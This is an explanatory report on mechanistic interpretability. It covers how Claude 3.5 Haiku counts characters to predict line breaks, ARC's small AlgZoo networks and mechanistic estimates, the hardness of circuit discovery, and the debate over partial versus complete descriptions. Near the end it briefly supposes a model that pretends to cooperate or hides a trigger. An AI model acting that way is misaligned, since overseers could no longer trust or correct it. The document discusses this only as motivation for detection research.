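The clearest algorithm found so far in a widely used language model predicts line breaks. In text with a fixed width, such as old emails, a writer starts a new line when the next word doesn't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. The model receives tokens, not characters, and isn't given the width, but by the third line it predicts breaks in the right places with high probability, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

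In code, the method they found is roughly:

```
count     = characters since the last line break
width     = length of the previous lines
remaining = width - count
if length(next_word) > remaining: start a new line
```

When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at a width of 40 characters, the line "dedicated to the proposition that all" uses 37 and leaves 3. The next word, "men", needs 4 including the space, so it starts a new line.

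A programmer would store `count` as an integer. The LSTMs that learned to count a's and b's stored it as a single number that grew by a fixed step. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages.

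They argue that if 150 counts lay along a straight line, the model would have to either pack them closely, which makes 41 and 42 hard to tell apart, or let the activations become very large. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts reasonably far apart without very large activations.

The other reason is that rotating a curve makes it easy to compare `count` with `width`. An attention head compares two quantities by multiplying vectors. If both were positions on a straight line, the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text. Suppose instead that each number n sits at an angle of 2n degrees on a circle of radius 1, which is a much simpler curve than the model's. A count of 42 is then at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates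 counts by 16° makes the two coincide, so their product reaches its maximum of 1. With a count of 20, the angles differ by 44° after the rotation and the product is 0.72. The same rotation works for a count of 72 and a width of 80, so this head detects "8 characters left" at any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets. One alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but their combined output distinguishes all the values that matter. Near the end of the model, `remaining` and the length of the next word lie along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

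They also changed the model's character count directly. In one prompt with a line width of 50, the line so far has 42 characters and the rest of the sentence, " aluminum.", needs ten, so the model starts a new line. They replaced the activations for 42 with the average for another count, in only the six dimensions, and this changed whether the model started a new line. When they removed these dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse where a line break came next and barely changed elsewhere.

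The first line of the code leaves out the messiest part of the computation, which is how the model counts characters. Several attention heads each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and correct it if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. No component adds up characters one by one. For example, a head might attend to the last line break for the first four tokens and indicate a count of about 16 during that time. Other heads switch at other points, and their outputs add up to the curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count well (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads in the first two layers do slightly better (0.97). Even so, probes that read the count from the activations are typically off by about five characters. `count` is therefore an estimate, and a faithful program would have to include its errors. Gurnee and colleagues also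 leave open how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an ideal helix fitted the curve of a language model's activations fairly well for counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69), but poorly when the range extended to 300 (R² = 0.18). Removing the helix's directions had little effect on line breaking within the shorter range but impaired it more at larger widths. The helix has only three dimensions, so the model may have used parts of the curve that the helix leaves out.

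Finding the algorithm took a lot of human work. Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes for quantities they expected to find, but made little progress because the model combined quantities differently than they expected. They succeeded after looking at features from a large dictionary, which is related to the sparse autoencoders above. Ten of these features respond to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35–55 and 45–65, which suggested that they were pieces of one curve. They warn that this kind of analysis is laborious, and much harder when nobody knows in advance which quantity a curve might represent.

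Automatic labels don't yet solve this problem. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-break experiments on openly available models and finds similar features, each most active around a particular position in the line. The automatically written labels for these features often don't mention counting.

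## Why is it hard to go beyond small networks and simple tasks?

Size is only part of what makes language models hard to describe as programs, because researchers have also failed to fully explain some networks with a few hundred parameters. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each learned a simple algorithmic task. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they failed to understand another, with 432 parameters, as well.

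### A network with ten parameters

The networks that ARC studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With only two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one. ARC's network for that case has two hidden units and ten weights. The researchers also built a perfect version by hand, which amounts to this program:

```
p, q = 0, 0
for x in (x0, x1):
    p, q = ReLU(q - p + x), ReLU(p - q - x)
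score0 = p - q
score1 = q - p
```

After the first number, p − q equals x0. After the second, p is ReLU(x1 − x0) and q is ReLU(x0 − x1), so `score0` is x1 − x0. For the inputs 0.5 and 1.2, the scores are 0.7 and −0.7, and the network correctly picks position 0.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy values. Its two scores differ by

score1 − score0 = a0 · x0 − a1 · x1

where a0 and a1 are positive. Their values depend on which of six wedges of the plane the point (x0, x1) lies in. The difference should be positive whenever x0 is larger. In four wedges, it always has the right sign. The other two contain the line x0 = x1, where the close calls are, and there a0 and a1 agree to about one part in 2,048. If a0 is 1 and a1 is 1.0005, the network gets 1.0002 and 1 the wrong way round, because 1.0002 − 1.0005 is negative.

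The line where the network switches its answer is about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct one. This leaves two thin wedges of wrong answers, one on each side of the origin, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. ARC draws both numbers from a normal distribution, so every direction is equally likely, and the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The measured error rate is very close to that.

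### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate, because it derives the network's accuracy from the weights instead of running the network on examples. In ARC's view, explaining a network's good performance amounts to producing such an estimate. Some estimates are crude. For a network that chooses between ten positions, an accuracy of 10% is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with the error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as accurate as one from tens of thousands of samples.

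Mechanistic estimates are less rigorous than the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, which must assume the worst about whatever they leave unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming instead that parts with no known structure behave as if they were random. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, and anyone who finds a pattern can revise it. ARC applied this approach to the network that Gross and colleagues had trained to find the largest of four numbers, and its estimate was much closer to the network's true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs were.

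Surprise accounting measures how much an explanation explains. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The total surprise is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning everything that worked out by coincidence, plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves that feed a final gate, and it returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs:

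| What one has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate returns TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so after the first discovery each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The last discovery is that one half computes the opposite of the other, so the OR gate computes "A or not A", which is always true.

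For the ten-parameter network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits. Comparing a0 with a1 takes 4 bits for the four safe wedges and 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. ARC judges 40 bits to be plausible for this network, but nobody measured the optimisation. The length of the weights gives only an upper limit, which would be 320 bits for ten 32-bit numbers.

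Under this score, a lookup table of memorised facts is a good explanation unless a rule has lower total surprise.

### Where the analysis of 432 parameters stopped

Checking each wedge-shaped region separately works for lists of two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

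The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for meaningful variables. Units 2 and 4 form a nearly separate part of the network. With slightly simplified weights, they follow this rule:

```
n2, n4 = ReLU(n2 + n4), ReLU(x - n2 - n4)
```

The sum n2 + n4 is the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. At each step, unit 2 stores the old maximum m, and unit 4 stores the amount, if any, by which the new number x exceeds it. Their sum is therefore m + ReLU(x − m), the same formula for the maximum as in the one-neuron network at the beginning of this report.

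| Number read | n2 | n4 | Largest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. At the end of this example, the latest number is 0.9 and the maximum is 1.1, so unit 7 is at 0.2. Unit 6 computes the same difference but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum. That number is 1.1 here, and without it the largest of the four numbers is 0.9, so unit 6 is at 0. Unit 1 leaves out the number before that.

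ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network must use a method that needs fewer units. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design. The researchers also could not explain how the small errors in their approximations add up. This left them with a partial description of the network but no good estimate of its accuracy, so they published the problem as a challenge.

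Some readers took up ARC's challenge. One found that the input to four of the units is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992). Another found that removing almost any unit makes the network perform much worse, and that the hidden state seems to encode positions along a spiral. Neither analysis led to the estimate ARC had asked for.

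ARC has since made progress on a different problem, estimating the average output of a feed-forward network with random weights over random inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate this average by passing a description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron's input before the ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

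This works because activations in a wide random network are close to normally distributed, and the method tracks only the main deviations. Training can make other deviations important, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests the method would need "advice" about which ones to track. The advice would have to change with every training step, and ARC expects this to be much harder than handling random networks. The current methods also break down as networks get deeper. ARC's public contest to improve them also uses random networks, because trained ones are difficult "even for tiny models".

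### Why MIPS could succeed where ARC failed

MIPS extracted perfectly accurate programs from recurrent networks, some of which had more hidden units than ARC's. This is compatible with ARC's result because ARC used different networks and different tests.

The MIPS networks took whole numbers as input, so their hidden states often fell into clusters or onto a grid, and MIPS could label them. ARC's networks take real numbers, and their hidden states vary continuously, so there are no clusters to label. MIPS also failed when networks computed with continuous quantities.

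Michaud and colleagues kept only networks that got every answer right on a test batch, so a program that solves the task also reproduces the network's answers. ARC's network makes mistakes on 4.7% of lists. Anyone can write a short program for the task itself:

```
i = position of the largest number
answer = position of the largest number other than number i
```

This program agrees with the 432-parameter network about 95% of the time, above the 90% match that Huang and colleagues require of a decompiled transformer. But it came from the task description, not the weights, and it can't predict which lists the network gets wrong. ARC asks for an explanation of the network's errors as well as its successes.

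### Missing variables, long programs and unsuitable languages

The right variables can be hard to find, as the dense units in ARC's network show. Superposition makes them hard to find in larger networks too. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, but it may split one quantity into several features, as it did with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Weight-sparse training discourages superposition from the start but requires a lot of computation.

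Even with the right variables, a complete description can be far too long. The initial program for one four-layer transformer had more than 16 million lines, and ARC's linear regions multiply similarly. Pruning and symmetries can shrink such descriptions, but only if most paths don't matter or do the same thing. In the 432-parameter network, most units seem to matter, and they do different things.

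Continuous variables need formulas instead of tables. Symbolic regression can find formulas for small modules, and a curve can represent a variable such as the character count. Either way, the program is approximate, and someone has to work out how its errors affect later steps. If a computation has 100 steps and a program gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, all 100 steps are right only 37% of the time.

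The choice of language matters too. ARC described part of its network in terms of maxima, which MIPS's formula language lacks. A larger language could include them, but every addition makes the search longer. Doubling the number of symbols from 10 to 20 raises the number of six-symbol strings from 1 million to 64 million. Language models avoid an exhaustive search by guessing which operations are likely, but they may then describe a familiar algorithm that the network doesn't use.

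### What the hardness results imply

Finding the circuit is itself a difficult problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses it for feed-forward networks. In one version, the task is to find at most u neurons that produce the same output as the whole network on a given input. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

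Finding a circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and many versions of the problem remain hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input can make the problem harder, because even checking a single candidate may then be difficult.

Circuits that meet weaker requirements take much less computation to find. Suppose we remove neurons one at a time until none are left. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a removal must break the behaviour. A binary search can find such a point in about ten tests for a network with 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit has one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, but any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

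Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much such distinctions matter with a toy network that has six components. It combines them with exclusive or (⊕), and its output always equals the second of its two inputs:

| Component | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x2 | x1 | x1 | x1 ⊕ x2 | x1 ⊕ x2 | 0 |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} works because the two copies of x1 cancel. It isn't minimal, since v1 works on its own, but it looks minimal because removing any one component breaks it. The circuit {v2, v4} also works, and neither component works alone. A researcher who found {v2, v4} would write `x1 ^ (x1 ^ x2)`, although `x2` is enough.

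Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the network's output throughout a continuous region of inputs. In their experiments on image networks, circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs no longer stayed close to the network's output after tiny changes to the input.

The hardness results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, but they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. The proofs typically build networks that encode other hard problems, and gradient descent may rarely produce such networks. The graph network that learned Bellman-Ford, for example, was an easy case. Researchers can also design training to make circuits easier to find.

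Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because little is known about which networks researchers will face. They add that experiments suggest real cases are at least as hard, since existing methods often disagree or return circuits that don't match the network. But poor methods could produce the same results on easy problems.

A circuit is also only part of a program, because someone still has to work out what its components compute. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the number of possible interpretations of a circuit grows exponentially with its size. Even that paper's very small networks had too many circuits to test, so the researchers checked only those that left out more than 30% of the components.

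### Does a short program exist?

All of these remedies assume that there is a reasonably short program to find. That assumption can fail even when short code produced the training data, as a 2023 puzzle by the researcher Stephen Casper shows. Casper trained a small transformer on labels from a secret function and asked people to recover the function. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, the solvers report that they understood how the network assigns its labels but argue that nobody could feasibly recover the function from the network, because the network never learned it.

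When a model is trained on varied text, nobody has written the function it is meant to learn. Some of what it learns can't be compressed much. Suppose a model has learned a million unrelated facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers. Any program that reproduces them has to store about 10 bits per fact, or more than a megabyte in total. A complete description of the model might therefore consist of some code and a very large table. Even arithmetic may need a long list of rules if the model does it with a bag of heuristics.

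The alternative is to write many partial programs, such as the induction head and the line-break algorithm, that each describe one behaviour. But a collection of them doesn't specify when each one applies or how they affect each other, and it leaves out whatever nobody thought to look for.

A mid-sized example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse engineered a recurrent network that plays it. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly 3,000 times as many as ARC's. It stores its plan as maps of the board. A high value at a square in one of these maps means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. In outline, the planning works like this:

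```
mark possible pushes at the boxes and targets
repeat:
    extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets
    where a path meets an obstacle, erase its last steps
```

Erasing the blocked steps lets another path emerge, much as a search program backtracks from a dead end. This outline is readable and covers much of what the network does, but it doesn't specify every weight's role or predict how often the network fails. The network's layout also helped, since each map lines up with the board and the same weights apply at every square. So the Sokoban result isn't evidence that ARC's smaller network should have been easy.

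### How complete does a description need to be?

In late 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether a complete description is worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks because they found progress disappointing. They now prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. On this view, a partial program is good enough if it helps predict or change the behaviour in question.

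Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism helps most when several explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be pretending to cooperate. Gao also argues that this understanding is more likely to hold up in new situations, and cites the small, carefully tested circuits in sparse models as a sign that the field is still making progress.

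ARC sides with the ambitious camp but thinks it has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC considers fully understanding the AlgZoo networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That seems too strong, because a larger network has room for a cleaner method than one with very few units, which may have to pack its computation tightly. For example, ARC's own 22-unit design is more accurate and easier to explain than the trained 16-unit network.

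The case for partial descriptions looks stronger at present for debugging a known behaviour, because they already predict some errors, while complete descriptions exist only for very small networks. The case for complete descriptions is strongest when the goal is to show that something is absent. Even many accurate partial programs can't establish that a model has no hidden trigger, because the trigger could be in the part they leave out.

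Random testing can also miss events much rarer than 1 in N, where N is the number of samples. ARC reports that, on random networks, its estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true value for events 100 times rarer than that, with a similar amount of computation. If such methods ever work on trained networks, they could reveal rare dangerous behaviour without producing a program that anyone can read. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not be interpretability.
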